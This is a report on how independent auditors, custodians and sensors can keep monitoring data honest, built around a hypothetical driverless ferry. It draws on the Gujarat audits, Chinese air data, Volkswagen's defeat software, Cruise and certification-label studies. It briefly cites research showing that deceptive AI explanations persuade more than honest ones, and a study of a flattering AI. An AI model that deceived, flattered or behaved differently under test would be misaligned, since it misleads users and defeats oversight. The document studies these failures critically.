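- In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees per audit, depending on how closely their readings matched the colleges'.

The colleges also checked some plants audited under the old rules, and the auditors of those plants did not expect the checks. These auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, with 73% just below it, at 75% to 100% of the limit. The colleges found only 19% of plants in that range and 59% over the limit.

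Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. The factories then reduced their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest ones reduced theirs most.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time. Such a firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant under the new rules than at a plant under the old ones. Incompetence can't explain that difference, because the firm had the same skills at both plants.

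Duflo and colleagues introduced the rules as a package, so they cannot tell how much each one contributed. They argue that the rules depend on each other, since without repeat visits, for instance, a factory could bribe its assigned auditor. Some false reporting continued. Auditors under the new rules still placed 39% of plants in the band just below the particle limit, where the colleges found 14%.

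The company that sells a monitoring program wants to be hired again. If ferry makers choose their own monitoring company, one may win more business by changing a single threshold so that its monitors rarely raise alarms. The Gujarat study is therefore a good reason to make whoever configures a monitor financially independent, though it does not show how large the effect would be for software. Assigning monitoring companies at random would also not help if none of the available monitors could detect kayaks at dusk.

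### Readings that nobody could edit on the way

Local officials in China used to collect air-quality readings and send them to the central government, which did not validate them. The officials' promotion depended partly on clean air, so they had a reason to leave out bad hours or understate pollution. From 2012, stations began automatically sending readings directly to the central government in real time, and software raised an alert if readings from neighbouring stations were inconsistent.

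Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, compared readings from 654 stations in 123 cities just before and just after each city automated its reporting. Automating a report does not make the air dirtier, so a sudden jump in reported pollution would suggest that the earlier figures had been too low. They focused on PM10, particles up to 10 micrometres across, because the stations used the same PM10 instruments before and after the change.

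After automation, reported PM10 jumped by about 35 micrograms per cubic metre, or 35% of the post-automation average. Satellite measurements of haze showed no jump. Reported nitrogen dioxide rose by only 6%, and sulphur dioxide showed no clear change. PM10 determined the official pollution index more than 90% of the time, so officials had much less to gain from falsifying readings of the two gases. Careless record-keeping would probably have affected all three pollutants.

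Greenstone and colleagues could estimate the jump separately for 74 cities, and 33 of them had a statistically significant increase. Underreporting was worse in poorer cities and in more polluted ones.

This is strong evidence that automation can remove a distortion without changing the instrument, if the readings are sent beyond local control before anyone can edit them. A ferry could likewise send its data ashore as it records them. However, China introduced live transmission, automatic comparisons and hourly publication together, so the study does not show what live transmission would have achieved alone.

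The ferry's data also differ from PM10 readings because an air-quality instrument measures a physical quantity, while much of what the ferry records is its software's interpretation. If the software mistakes a canoe for a log, live transmission will send that mistake ashore unchanged. There are also no satellite counts of canoes to check the ferry's records against.

### Cotton, water and contracts

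Some Chinese officials responded by tampering with the air that reached the sensors. Caixin (2017) reports that police arrested five environmental officials in Xi'an for acts that included stuffing cotton yarn into the pipes of air-quality detectors. Officials elsewhere sprayed water near the sensors. Even a perfectly secure data link would have transmitted these false readings. But according to Sixth Tone's *Xian Air Quality Station Accused of Tampering With Sensors*, the national oversight body became suspicious when it saw the data, so central collection helped expose the tampering. Caixin's *Nation Criminalizes Tampering with Air Pollution Data* (2016) reports that China then made such manipulation a crime.

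In 2016 the central government also took control of the stations from local officials. It chose six private firms to run nearly 1,500 stations, assigned each firm a set of cities and paid the operating costs itself. On paper, the firms were financially independent of the cities whose air they measured.

*Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026) identifies a way for cities to get round this. City governments also buy monitoring equipment and services for their own use. After the reform, the chance that a city gave such a contract in a given quarter to the firm running its stations rose by 16.6 percentage points relative to the other five firms, from a base of 12.5%. Once a city had signed such a contract with that firm, its stations reported 3.3% to 5% less pollution, while satellite readings showed no significant change. Cities also penalised fewer factories near the stations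 for air pollution, relative to factories farther away.

The cities decided when to sign these contracts, so this evidence is weaker than a randomised trial. However, reported pollution was not already drifting before the contracts, and the rise in contracts came mainly from cities whose leaders were still young enough for promotion. The distortion was much smaller than the 35% jump when monitoring was automated. The two figures are not strictly comparable, but the reforms had probably left China with far better data than before.

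For the ferry, this means considering more than the monitoring fee, because a classification society that the maker didn't pay for monitoring could still want to sell the maker other services.

### Four kinds of distortion

People can mislead with monitoring data in at least four ways. Suppose the ferry passes 8 metres from a kayak:

- **Altering data:** An engineer changes the logged distance from 8 metres to 18.
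- **Withholding data:** The log is correct, but the maker leaves the incident out of its report to the authority.
- **Choosing what to record:** The ferry logs its distance only from objects that its software has recognised, and it never recognised the kayak.
- **Setting thresholds:** The maker counts only passes closer than 5 metres as near misses, so this one does not count.

Whoever controls the data can mislead without falsifying any readings, by leaving some out. China's old rules made this possible. Officials needed readings from only five days to calculate a monthly PM10 average and from 60 days for a yearly one, so they could drop the worst weeks. The rules now require 27 days a month and 324 a year.

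A fixed threshold also makes cheating easier, because a cheater knows exactly how far a reading has to move. From 2003, a Chinese city needed a pollution score of 100 or less, called a "blue sky" day, on at least 80% of days to qualify for a national environmental award. In *Gaming in Air Pollution Data*, Chen, Jin and colleagues examined the scores of 37 large cities from 2000 to 2009 and found a significant break in the distribution at 100, which was larger after 2003.

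An assessor could look for a similar pattern in the ferry's log, such as many passes at 20 metres and hardly any at 19. But a ferry programmed to stay at least 20 metres away would produce the same pattern in an accurate log. The Gujarat researchers faced this problem too, because factories might have been aiming to just meet the limit. They could reject that explanation only because the colleges had taken their own readings.

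### Cars that recognised a test

Volkswagen misled American regulators even though their test equipment worked correctly. The regulators tested new cars on rollers in a laboratory, following a published pattern of speeds. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* reports that the company's engineers could not design a diesel engine that would both meet new limits on nitrogen oxides and sell well, so they wrote software that recognised the test pattern. The software kept emissions within the limits during a test but reduced the emission controls on the road, where the car emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount.

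Volkswagen sold about 590,000 cars in the United States with software that could recognise an emissions test. In 2014 its engineers made the software better at this by adding a check on the steering wheel's angle. They installed the change in existing cars through a software update, and the company told regulators and customers that the update improved durability and emissions. A regulator that relies on a ferry maker's own description of an update could be misled in the same way.

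To win approval, each Volkswagen model needed an on-board diagnostic system that could monitor every part affecting emissions. Volkswagen supplied this system, and it did not expose the company's fraud. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed it by measuring emissions on the road and finding large differences from the laboratory results. Volkswagen employees then misled regulators for more than 18 months with data and presentations that suggested innocent technical faults.

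The Volkswagen case comes closest to choosing what to record. Volkswagen made the car run clean whenever the laboratory was measuring, so it did not need to alter the laboratory's results.

Continuous monitoring is a good defence because there is no separate test for the software to detect. It works less well if an outsider monitors only some of the ferries and the software can detect which ones. The authority could fit identical housings to every ferry, put cameras in a few of them, and move the cameras around without announcing it.

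### A video without an explanation

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. Its detection system did not register that she was underneath, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet.

By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging, according to Luu's notes on the law firm Quinn Emanuel's investigation report, which Cruise published. Employees met federal regulators that morning and tried to show them a video of the whole accident, but technical problems stopped the dragging footage from playing, and the employees did not mention the dragging. That afternoon, Cruise filed a written report that also left it out, although the regulators required a description of events after the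 crash.

Cruise gave the regulator a copy of the full video the same day. But the company did not correct its report, even when it filed another one ten days after the accident, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Cruise later agreed to pay a $500,000 fine and accepted responsibility for a charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation.

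Quinn Emanuel had been more lenient. OPB's *GM's driverless car company Cruise is under investigation by several agencies* (2024) reports that the firm did not conclude that Cruise had intentionally misled regulators. Fortune (2024) quotes the firm's criticism of Cruise's "passive, nontransparent approach" to disclosure. On either view, Cruise handed over an unaltered video that contained the most important fact, but left that fact out of its own account.

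The accident also shows why a recorder should keep raw sensor data. The car's software did not detect that a woman was underneath. A log of only the software's conclusions would probably have recorded a collision, a stop and a routine attempt to pull over.

### Who may see a car's crash data?

Disputes about Tesla concern both withheld records and what outsiders are allowed to read. A person must supervise Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, so these cases differ from an accident with a driverless ferry. But people investigating a crash often depend in the same way on records that the maker holds.

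*Tesla Autopilot was on in I-35 crash that killed its driver* (Lambert, September 2026) reports on a Model Y that left a Missouri motorway. Tesla stated in its own filing that driver assistance was engaged, but the public can read only a redacted version. A year earlier, a jury found Tesla partly liable for another fatal Autopilot crash and ordered it to pay more than $200 million. *Elon Says Teslas Drive Themselves* (Techdirt, 2025), an opinion piece, accuses the company of trying to hide crash data from the court.

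The argument also applies to test records. Law360's *Tesla Faces Case-Ending Sanctions In Fla. Fatal Crash Suit* reports that the family of a 19-year-old woman has asked a Florida court to penalise Tesla. The family alleges that the company repeatedly refused to hand over records of tests in which objects struck the underside of its cars.

Outside investigators can also help a manufacturer. After a Tesla hit a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman, the NTSB found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down and overridden Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. Critics of Tesla would have had more reason to doubt this account if it had come only from the company.

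### Remedies and the distortions they stop

No single safeguard deals with all four distortions, so an authority would need to combine several:

| Safeguard | What it stops or exposes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Tamper-evident log | Altering or deleting old entries | False readings, selective recording, lenient thresholds |
| Custody by a third party | Withholding or altering data after the ferry sends them | What the ferry chooses to send, and favours between custodian and maker |
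| Direct access for inspectors | Withholding, and summaries that hide a breach with a lenient threshold | Events that the ferry never recorded |
| Random assignment and central payment | Auditors who falsify readings or relax thresholds to keep a client | Data that the maker hides from the auditor |
| Sensors that the regulator owns | False readings and selective recording of outside events | What happens inside the software |

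A tamper-evident log uses a mathematical function, H, that turns data of any length into a short fingerprint. Even a tiny change to the data produces a completely different fingerprint. The recorder calculates each fingerprint, h, from the new entry and the previous fingerprint:

hₙ = H(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁)

Suppose the ferry sends its latest fingerprint to the authority every minute. If an engineer later changes the recorded distance from the kayak or deletes the entry, the fingerprints from that point on will no longer match the authority's copies. Without those copies ashore, the engineer could recalculate the whole chain and leave no trace. A sealed, crash-resistant case also protects the log if the ferry sinks or someone tries to swap the memory.

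Under third-party custody, the ferry sends the data themselves to an outside body, which stores them and decides who sees them under rules agreed beforehand. The maker then can't get rid of a file that makes it look bad. But the custodian has to be independent of the maker. Volkswagen's plea agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice describes an engineering company whose employees helped create the cheating software. Volkswagen owned half of that company and was its largest customer.

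The same agreement contains a useful rule for custodians. Volkswagen had to accept an independent monitor of its conduct for three years. The company proposed three candidates, and the government could choose one or ask for more. Volkswagen promised not to hire the monitor or the monitor's firm for at least two years afterwards, and not to discuss hiring them during the monitor's term. A ban like this would prevent some of the favours that Fisman and colleagues found in China, but for the ferry's custodian it would need to cover every kind of contract.

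With direct access, an inspector can open the ferry's original records without asking the maker for a selection. After an accident, the inspector could retrieve the video, the sensor data and the software's decisions for the minutes before and after it. The inspector could also recount near misses with a threshold of 10 metres instead of the maker's 5. American regulators had the Cruise video within a day of the accident, but a copy is of little use if nobody watches it. The ferry should therefore send an alert with a link to the footage after every impact or unplanned stop.

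For central assignment, the authority could collect a fee from all ferry operators, draw an auditor for each ferry from a qualified pool and pay the auditor from the common fund. It would then repeat a random sample of the auditor's checks, as the colleges did in Gujarat. If it repeated 20% of checks, ten separate false readings would have only about an 11% chance of all escaping a repeat:

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11

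A repeated check must also be able to reveal a false report, which is easier for a factory's steady emissions than for a kayak that has since left the area. If only two companies can examine the ferry's software, choosing between them at random offers little protection against an auditor becoming too close to the company it audits.

Duplicate sensors solve the problem of the vanished kayak by recording it twice. The authority could put a radar ashore at a narrow part of the route and a camera on the ferry's mast, then compare their records with the ferry's log. An unexplained difference would justify an investigation. A satellite provided this kind of independent check in the Chinese studies, and portable equipment provided it for Volkswagen's cars. Volkswagen's settlement required the company to test its vehicles in use with the same type of equipment. The company ran those tests itself,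 so a regulator copying the idea should control some of the equipment.

The authority should set thresholds before the data arrive and publish any later change with the reasons for it. The stored records should keep the original distances so that anyone with access can see what the result would be under a different threshold.

### A proposal for independent audits

Falco, Shneiderman and colleagues, in *Governing AI Safety through Independent Audits*, combine several of these ideas. The 20 authors come from universities, government agencies and companies, and include a former chairman of the NTSB. They propose that independent auditors examine highly automated systems in three respects:

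- The developer assesses the risks before the system enters use, including risks to people who are not its users.
- The system keeps an operation audit trail, modelled on an aircraft's flight recorder, that captures failures, near misses and their surroundings.
- The system complies with the rules of each place and industry in which it works.

Each industry would decide which systems need such audits and what their recorders must capture. A medical device might log every key press, while a ferry might log objects, distances and steering commands. Investigators would combine these records with witness testimony and physical evidence. Under the proposal, developers would also publish anonymised incident data. This would go further than aviation, where airlines disclose individual incidents voluntarily and the public sees only approved analyses of the combined data.

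Insurers, courts and government agencies could enforce the audits. An insurer, for example, might refuse to cover a ferry that lacks a risk assessment and continuous logs. Falco and colleagues describe a self-driving car whose sensors go out of alignment after a garage repairs a flat tyre. To decide who should pay for the resulting crash, the insurer would need a record of everyone who had worked on the car.

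The proposal is weaker on who chooses and pays the auditor. It is modeled on financial auditing and relies on licensing, fines, disbarment and damage to an auditor's reputation to deter false reports. Auditors in Gujarat already risked losing their certification, but false reports were still common. Assigning and paying auditors centrally, along with repeated checks, would fill much of this gap.

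The proposed audit rules would also be pass-or-fail. That makes results easy to compare, but it creates the kind of cutoff that Chinese cities gamed. An auditor could reduce the temptation by publishing how far the ferry was from each limit as well as whether it passed. The paper reports no trial of the scheme, and its authors accept that it needs testing on working systems.

### Developers' objections

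The ferry's cameras film passengers, kayakers and people on the shore, so privacy is a serious concern. The recorder could overwrite ordinary footage after a few days and keep only the minutes around an incident, which investigators could view under strict conditions. Published records could omit names and faces. This would protect passengers better than companies, since a collision on a route with only one driverless ferry would reveal which company was involved. Somebody must also define an incident, and if the definition is too narrow, the recorder would delete the footage of every kayak the software had missed. Keeping random samples of ordinary footage would reduce that risk.

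Developers can also object that an outside connection gives attackers a way in. A one-way link, which physically lets data out but not in, answers most of this objection for a monitor that only observes. It does not protect the data stored ashore, which would include records from many ferries and attract thieves. Falco and colleagues also suggest a local network that would compel machines to obey the area's rules. That would require a channel into the ferry's controls, and they concede that the network would have to withstand inevitable attacks.

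One proposal for protecting trade secrets is to let an auditor see the details and give the public only the result. Regulators already receive confidential designs, but companies can misrepresent them. American rules required Volkswagen to describe and justify every device that could change how its emission controls worked, and the company lied about them. Confidential disclosure should therefore be checked against independent measurements. When someone dies, the public also needs more than the auditor's result, so the authority, not the maker, should decide what to redact.

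The cost depends on the safeguard. Sending a common 32-byte fingerprint every minute takes about 17 megabytes a year, less than a few minutes of good video. Honest human work costs more. Auditors in the Gujarat experiment received nearly twice the going rate, although the cheaper audits often contained invented readings. China expected its new air-quality network to cost more than 2 billion yuan, but most of that paid for instruments to measure pollutants it had not measured before. An authority could keep costs down by sharing one custodian among many operators and moving a few of its own sensors between ferries.

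Lawsuits give developers another reason to resist, because a detailed record of a mistake may help the people who sue them. Falco and colleagues suggest compensating victims without requiring them to prove fault, as many countries do for injuries at work, so that companies have less reason to hide what went wrong. Even then, a maker with a bad record could lose customers. The authority would therefore have to specify the minimum that every ferry records, or makers could avoid scrutiny by recording less.

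## Does an independent verifier make people trust the evidence, and should it?

Sealed logs and centrally paid auditors can keep a ferry maker honest, but few passengers will read the logs. Most will decide whether to board based on what they can see, such as a classification society's certificate beside the gangway. Felt trust is the confidence a person has in the ferry, and warranted trust is the confidence the evidence justifies. A passenger who boards because the certificate looks official has felt trust, but that trust is warranted only if the tests behind the certificate were good.

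People can trust a system too much or too little. *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI* (2025) warns that those who overestimate a system may watch it less closely, while those who underestimate it may ignore it when it is right. A surveyor who overestimates the ferry's monitor may stop looking for canoes it missed.

### Authority and coherent stories

Haugen, who worked at a classification society, points out that people can trust a system without any objective evidence, for instance because someone in authority vouches for it. His examples are a doctor and an expert from a classification society with 150 years of successful history. People expect those in authority to make fewer mistakes, so they stop asking for the evidence. A standard can have the same effect. Some industries treat IEC 61508 as the safety standard, and makers gain credibility by saying they followed it. Haugen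 had seen no evidence on whether following the standard makes systems reliable or is only correlated with reliability.

Taken strictly, Haugen's warning would rule out most reliance on experts, but passengers cannot test ferries themselves. A long record of good judgement is also evidence if it concerns the same kind of question. A society's 150 years of surveys are good evidence of how well it judges steel hulls, but they provide very little evidence of how well it judges software that recognises canoes.

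Haugen, following Kahneman, argues that people also feel confident when information fits together and is easy to process, whether or not it is true. He considers a safety case just another coherent story if its evidence is not objective. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) supports the general point with an experiment on news headlines and trivia questions. An AI system called statements true or false, sometimes giving a reason. Deceptive systems that gave reasons convinced people more than honest systems did.

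Both effects can increase people's trust in an algorithm. Haugen warns against letting an algorithm become a "divine oracle" that outsiders cannot examine. People may then trust it because it seems expert and its output fits the story they have heard, without noticing the biases its builders put into it.

### A screen full of green

Suppose the ferry's safety case appears on a screen as twelve claims, all green. The display is easy to read and looks official, but it would look the same whether the canoe claim rested on 10,000 encounters or on three, and whether or not anyone had tested the monitor at dusk.

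The closest experiment to this situation is in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products* (Pfeuffer, 2026). Pfeuffer showed 100 people in Germany and Austria a series of invented smart fridges and voice assistants, most with a traffic-light label for trustworthiness. She assigned the colours at random, so they carried no information about the products. Even so, people's trust and their intention to use the product both rose from red to yellow to green. They rated unlabelled products about the same as yellow ones.

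Participants who considered themselves more knowledgeable about AI responded more strongly to the colours. This was understandable, because Pfeuffer had told them that the colours reflected seven European criteria for trustworthy AI, and they had little else to go on. But an official who looks only at the ferry's screen has similarly little evidence to judge by.

The screen would be less misleading if each box opened to show the number of trials, their date, who ran them and the software version. It should also have a fourth colour, perhaps grey, for untested claims.

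### What certification labels do to trust

Several experiments have tested whether a certificate makes people trust AI more. In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) surveyed 302 Swiss adults, matched to the population in age and gender. Each person rated their trust in two AI systems, one for a high-stakes task, such as medical diagnosis, and one for a low-stakes task, such as recommending music. They then read about a real Swiss label for digital services and rated the same systems again as if each had received it. Because the same people answered twice, some may have guessed which answer the researchers expected.

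de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, reduced that problem by showing the label to some people and not to others. Their main example was an invented program that screens job applications. In their second experiment, they also compared a simple label with one that listed seven requirements for trustworthy AI. The list raised people's belief in the program's competence by a further 0.55 points on a seven-point scale, although it gave no results for any of the requirements.

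Other researchers have found no general effect on trust. Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, asked people to imagine investing a €100,000 inheritance through an automated adviser. Some read that TÜV, a well-known German testing organisation, had certified the adviser, some read that it had been mathematically proven to work correctly, and a third group read nothing about checks. Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024), in *In seal we trust?*, likewise found that seals generally made no difference, although trust rose among people who trusted the institution behind the seal.

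| Study | Participants | Effect of the label on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Scharowski and colleagues | 302 | Up 9.1 points out of 100 for high-stakes tasks and 6.6 for low-stakes ones |
| de Almeida and colleagues, first experiment | 128 | Belief in competence up 0.95 on a seven-point scale |
| de Almeida and colleagues, second experiment | 232 | Up 2.06 with the simple label and 2.63 with the detailed one |
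| de Almeida and colleagues, third experiment | 846 | Up about 0.8 |
| Tausch and colleagues | 520, including 128 who had a human adviser | No significant effect: 3.16 out of 5 with no label, 3.06 if certified, 3.04 if proved |

One possible reason for the disagreement is that Tausch and colleagues were more candid about certification, stating in their description of the certified adviser that certification did not ensure the adviser worked correctly. If that statement cancelled the label's effect, part of the trust that labels produce elsewhere may depend on people believing that a label guarantees more than it does.

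People who read about the proof did not trust the adviser more, but they felt they understood it better. All participants then learned that their investment had either gained 10% or lost 3% a year, and this changed their trust substantially. One investment result is weak evidence about an adviser, because the market may have caused it, while a proof is very strong evidence for the property it covers. The participants gave more weight to the weaker evidence, and passengers might similarly let one widely reported near miss outweigh a year of blind trials.

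A certificate may also make people less careful. *Certified But Imperfect*, a summary by the company OwnYourAI, describes an experiment in which 644 people used an AI system for identifying bacterial infestation. Before using it, people trusted a certified version more than an uncertified one (3.53 against 3.19) and reported being less vigilant (3.67 against 3.87). After they had used it, its reliability mattered far more than its certificate. Poor performance disappointed people more when the system was certified, but certification also helped them follow an unreliable system's advice when that advice was correct.

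Stated trust is an imperfect guide to behaviour. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal dilemma with an AI system that tended to flatter them. The more explicit warnings lowered their trust by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations but had limited effect on how much its advice influenced them. So a survey showing that people trust a certified ferry more would not prove that more people would board it.

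These label experiments mostly compare a label with no label, so they do not show whether an outsider's certificate is more persuasive than a maker's own. Pfeuffer added advertising slogans to some products and found that they had no effect on trust, but a slogan such as "Listens. Thinks things through." is not a safety claim. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites research from several industries in which audits made organisations' claims more credible than self-reporting alone. However, the paper advocates auditing, and none of this research concerns a monitor on an autonomous vehicle.

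### Whom people want as the certifier

When Scharowski and colleagues asked who should award an AI label, 49% of participants named the government, 37% a non-governmental organisation and 5% a company. In separate interviews with 12 people, participants stressed that auditors should have no financial ties to the companies they audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* cites American polling in which people preferred independent experts to both company self-assessment and direct government testing. Respondents in both surveys preferred outsiders to companies but differed on the government's role.

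The polls on driverless vehicles are less specific. ITS Digest's *Survey Says* reports a poll released by Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, an American campaign group. In it, 71% supported minimum safety requirements for driverless cars, and 68% said that knowing companies had to meet such requirements before selling the cars would address their worries. Smart Cities Dive reports a survey in which 72% wanted a "vision test" of whether the vehicles can identify people and objects.

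We cannot tell from these answers who people think should run the test. A government can set a requirement and let makers certify that they meet it, as American carmakers do for conventional cars. Axios' *The case for certifying AVs before they take to the road* (2019) argued that third-party certification could improve public trust in driverless vehicles, but that was a prediction. Passengers might not know whether to count a classification society as independent, since it is independent of the ferry maker but charges shipowners for its work.

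The preference for outsiders is at least partly warranted. Auditors in Gujarat reported far more honestly once the factories no longer chose and paid them. But independence only gives people a reason to believe that a verifier will report what it finds, not that it can detect hazards such as a kayak at dusk.

### The surveyor who reviews alerts

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated aid's output even when it is wrong. *Healthy distrust in AI systems* (2025) mentions time pressure as one condition in which people rely too much on such aids. *To Boldly Go Where AI Must Not Go Alone* recounts a long-standing observation that operators monitor a system less actively as it becomes more reliable, and may become less able to notice its failures.

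*Exploring Trust and Performance in Human-Automation Interaction* gives the hypothetical example of a pharmacist who fills pill bottles, which an AI vision system checks before they go to patients. If she puts in the wrong pills and the system passes them, she is falsely reassured and has less reason to look again. A surveyor who thinks a dark shape on the ferry's recording is probably a log would be in the same position if the monitor had also labelled it a log.

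A surveyor who works from a monitor's alerts also sees only part of the record. Suppose the ferry meets 10,000 floating objects in a season, and its software makes a dangerous mistake with ten of them. The monitor flags nine of the mistakes and 90 harmless encounters. The surveyor has 99 alerts to review, of which one in 11 is real, and may get into the habit of dismissing them. The tenth mistake is among the 9,901 encounters that raised no alert. Checking 100 of those at random would give the surveyor about a 1% chance of finding it.

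A surveyor's signature adds little evidence to the monitor's verdict if the surveyor nearly always agrees with the monitor. The society could make the review more independent by having surveyors record their own judgement of a clip before they see the monitor's. It could also plant recordings of known mistakes among the clips, including some that the monitor had passed. If surveyors caught only eight of 20 planted mistakes, the safety case should not assume that human review catches most of what the monitor misses.

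There is little direct evidence on this. The experiments described here tested how people responded to financial advisers, household products and hiring programs. None tested trained surveyors reviewing a ship's alerts. Surveyors have expertise and professional duties that those participants lacked, but they also have long queues of alerts and may be reviewing a monitor that their own employer certified.

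### What a certificate should disclose

*Verified, not generated* (2026) examines a university course in which students used AI-written study materials labelled as verified by a person. The students trusted the label because they knew the verifier from their tutorials. The paper warns that people could go on trusting such a label after the checking had become cursory, for instance because the amount of material had grown or an update had changed the AI's output. It recommends recording who checked what, and when.

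The Swiss label that Scharowski and colleagues studied lasts three years and includes two audits. A ferry with weekly software updates would go through about 156 versions in that time, so its certificate should name the version that the society tested.

The certificate should also include performance figures. Some people Scharowski and colleagues interviewed feared that a label without such figures could encourage "blind trust". A notice at the ferry terminal might report that the monitor detected 292 of 300 canoes in blind trials by day and 41 of 60 at dusk. Passengers could then reasonably trust it by day and distrust it at dusk. *Healthy distrust in AI systems* similarly argues that people should trust a system with the tasks it was trained for and distrust it beyond them.

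The same notice could list the monitor's known misses in service, identify who built, owns and pays for it, and link to the test method so that others could repeat the trials. Under one of the frameworks in Haugen's appendix, an organisation should also disclose whether it uses an algorithm at all. That disclosure is easy to overlook, but without it a passenger who reads that a ferry has "passed its annual survey" will probably assume that a person inspected it.

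Few passengers would study such a notice, but journalists, insurers and rival makers might, and passengers would benefit from their scrutiny. Disclosure could also make people trust a system too little. A maker that reports three misses may look worse than one that reports none because it never looked for any. The authority would therefore have to require the same trials and the same figures from every operator.

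It is an open question whether this would bring felt trust closer to warranted trust. Researchers could test it by showing people notices for several ferries whose real detection rates the researchers know, and seeing whether people are more willing to board the ferries with better monitors.

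## What do regulators accept as evidence today?

An authority can refuse to approve a vehicle without its monitor's detection rates. The most detailed international rules of this kind are for road vehicles. Suppose the ferry company also runs driverless shuttle buses between its terminal and the railway station. The shuttle's maker would have to convince an authority that the shuttle is safe, then keep watching it on the road and report what goes wrong. Regulators call this second duty in-service monitoring and reporting.

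### Two sets of UN rules

On 24 June 2026, the UN forum where governments agree technical rules for vehicles approved two sets of rules for automated driving, a UN Regulation and a Global Technical Regulation. Both apply to vehicles that do all the driving in conditions their makers specify, including cars that sometimes ask a person to take over. They have the same technical requirements but different legal force (Inside Global Tech, *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). The UN Regulation binds the countries that apply it, which also recognise each other's approvals. The European Union, Japan and South Korea use this system. The Global Technical Regulation is a template that countries such as the United States, China and Canada may write into their own law.

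The template is already official. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a collection of reports from the UN meetings, records that 12 parties voted for it, including the United States, China and the EU, and three abstained. The binding regulation, No. 185, is not yet in force. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* said it should take effect within about a month, but a formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, still lists it as a draft. Member countries have six months from that date to object, and unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect around the end of January 2027.

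### What the manufacturer must show

The manufacturer must first have a safety management system, meaning company procedures for finding and reducing risks from the first design to the last vehicle in service. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley, reports that the draft template required regular internal and external audits of this system. An auditor of the shuttle's maker might ask who can stop a software release and whether that person has ever done so. Under draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the approval authority, or a testing organisation it has appointed, also checks that the company's written safety policy covers certain topics. All this is circumstantial evidence in Haugen's sense, because a well-run company can still build a shuttle that fails to detect cyclists in fog.

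The manufacturer must also submit a safety case showing that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk and is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The draft required that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", but Sidley notes that it set no numerical performance limits. The draft guidance lets manufacturers choose how to apply the comparison with a careful driver, provided they explain their choice, and it favours no particular approach. One manufacturer might compare its shuttle with professional bus drivers and another with motorists in general. An assessor would have to judge whether each comparison was fair before looking at the results.

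Evidence for the safety case comes from simulation, test tracks and public roads. The rules require manufacturers to show that their simulations are credible. Suppose a simulator predicts that a shuttle will stop within 6 metres on wet cobbles, but the shuttle needs 7.5 metres on a test track. Every simulated test on wet cobbles in which the shuttle stopped with less than 1.5 metres to spare is then suspect. The manufacturer would have to correct the simulator and repeat those tests, or stop relying on them.

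Once the vehicle is in service, the manufacturer must monitor it, investigate safety-relevant events, report them to the authority and use the findings to update its hazard analysis. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* describes a duty to report "critical and significant occurrences".

Whether an event counts as an occurrence depends partly on definitions. For example, a vehicle that can't continue should put itself in a "mitigated risk condition", such as standing still on the shoulder of the road. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), an index of documents from the UN working groups, summarises a July revision to the guidance on vehicles that fail to do this. Under the revision, the vehicle is judged against the response its manufacturer described in the safety case. The revision also removes provisions about where the vehicle stops. The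 working group postponed the question of how to treat a vehicle that contributes to a crash by stopping in a bad place. A shuttle that stopped just past a blind bend might therefore not count as having failed if its manufacturer had documented that response.

The working groups are also considering near misses and other early signs of danger. The European Commission tested two possible indicators on recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, scoring how well each distinguished crashes from normal driving. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 and time to collision scored 0.832. The distance measure is therefore a reasonable way to find events worth investigating, but these results do not show that a fleet with fewer such events will have fewer crashes.

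Finally, each vehicle must carry a data recorder that protects its contents from unauthorised access and manipulation. Under the draft, the manufacturer had to provide the data in standard formats and the information needed to interpret them. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a proposal from May 2026, which the UN experts later revised, would have required the recorder to keep images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after. That window would cover most collisions and emergency stops, but not what the vehicle did a minute later.

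### What an authority can check for itself

The UN rules closely resemble Haugen's fallback arrangement, in which the manufacturer builds the monitor and an outsider assesses it. The manufacturer collects the operating data, analyses them and decides which events meet the definitions. FAME's *In-service reporting* (2025), an entry in a European glossary of automated driving, defines such reporting as "data reported by the manufacturer". The assessor is an approval authority in countries that approve vehicles before sale, and elsewhere may be another body designated by the government.

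Sidley reports that under the draft, the authority could check the manufacturer's evidence by demanding demonstrations, audits or additional tests. For example, it could send a child-sized dummy into the shuttle's path on a test track, or pick 20 of the manufacturer's simulated scenarios and have the shuttle drive them physically. Such tests would give the authority its own primary evidence about the software version it tested. For later versions, it would depend mainly on the manufacturer's reports.

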